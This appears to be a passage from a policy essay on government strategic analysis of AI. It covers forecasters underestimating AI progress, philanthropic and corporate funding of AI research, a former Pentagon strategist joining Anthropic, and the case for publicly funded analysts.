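*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026 by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records on other subjects, did worst. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

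An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

Both results are evidence against relying on people who are good at forecasting in general. But the errors are correlated. One unexpectedly fast period of progress makes nearly every cautious forecast from that time wrong, and a slow period would have made the company leaders wrong instead. The forecasts also concern test scores and sales over a year or two, so they provide little evidence about who can predict whether AI will favour attackers or whether a treaty will hold. Those predictions are harder to score and more important for strategy.

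Planners can still use these forecasts. If most forecasters have expected AI progress to come later than it did, a government should prepare for AI to arrive earlier than the median forecast and avoid plans that work only if it arrives on a particular date. Some consequences of AI's growth were also easy to foresee. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing could have predicted the AI industry's electricity shortage years ahead. If each year the computing used for the largest training runs grows fourfold and chips become a third more efficient, the electricity needed triples annually and is 27 times higher after three years. However, the right trend is easier to identify in hindsight, and such an office would also have followed some trends that stopped.

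### Philanthropists and companies as paymasters

RAND's large Air Force contract once let its staff choose their own questions. Today much of the independent work on advanced AI relies on philanthropy instead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics say the foundation has used its grants to spread its own view of AI's dangers in Washington. Its supporters can answer that it paid for this research when the government wouldn't, and that researchers can reach sound conclusions whoever pays them. Both sides may be right, but researchers in a field with one dominant donor will tend to study what that donor finds important.

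AI companies now do strategic analysis too. For OpenAI's study, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, none of whom was confident they could predict how AI would affect security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described leaders as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Pruet and colleagues conclude that governments need better information from AI laboratories, just as the early theorists of deterrence needed it from nuclear scientists. But most of those scientists worked for the government, which could see all their results, whereas OpenAI decides what to share.

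People are also moving to the AI companies. James Baker, who ran the Office of Net Assessment until Hegseth closed it in 2025, joined Anthropic in May 2026 as a "strategist-in-residence", according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*. He will lead work on AI's effects on American institutions and on competition with China. His old office had studied AI for years, and a 2016 summary predicted that robots and AI would make warfare cheaper and reduce the advantage of weapons such as $90 million jets. The drone war in Ukraine has since supported that prediction.

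Baker told Defense One, "We aren't spending enough time thinking about the implications of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. Anthropic is a sensible place to study that, since it can show him models and research that outsiders never see. But he used to advise the defense secretary and now works for a company that was in a legal fight with the Pentagon when he joined. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what the government concludes about China, export controls and the pace of AI research. Officials could therefore give his analysis less weight, even if it is excellent.

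### Should the government pay?

The argument for publicly funding strategic analysis of AI is much the same as for basic research. A good study of how to respond to an AI emergency would help the whole country, but no company could sell enough copies to pay for it, and a company has little reason to publish a study of its own possible failures. Government analysts can also combine secret intelligence on China with what American developers disclose. Many officials already take the danger seriously. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department or still did.

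Thirty analysts at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $15 million a year, within the Office of Net Assessment's old budget. Hiring them would be harder than funding them. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, notes that federal pay is capped at about $195,000 for most staff and $250,600 for the highest officials, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns over $500,000. A non-profit working under contract, like the original RAND, can pay more than the civil service.

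Public funding is also risky, because an administration can close an office whose conclusions it dislikes, as happened twice in 2025. That is a good reason to follow Allen and Chan's advice about diversity. If Congress, the Pentagon and several foundations each paid for some of the work, no single sponsor could end all of it, and readers could compare the conclusions of work funded by different sponsors.

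A more basic objection is that AI changes too fast for long studies. RAND finished one study in September 2018 but could not publish it until March 2020, with a preface warning that it no longer described the current state of the subject (RAND 2020). Another RAND study, published in January 2024, tested language models from 2023 and found that they gave no significant help to people planning a biological attack. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added special safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out such help.

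Most of the delay to the 2018 study came after RAND had finished. The sponsor received it that October and the public waited another 17 months, so faster clearance would have helped more than faster research. The biological study went out of date because it measured particular models, and a permanent team would solve this by repeating the test on each new model. Strategic questions change more slowly. Three that were open in 2017 are still open: whether a lead lasts, whether a country can verify a treaty, and who may order a data centre to shut down. Analysts can also tie a plan to an event instead of a date, by deciding in advance, for example, what the government will do when AI can carry out most AI research without people. Such a plan stays current even if the event comes three years early, as long as it is written by then.
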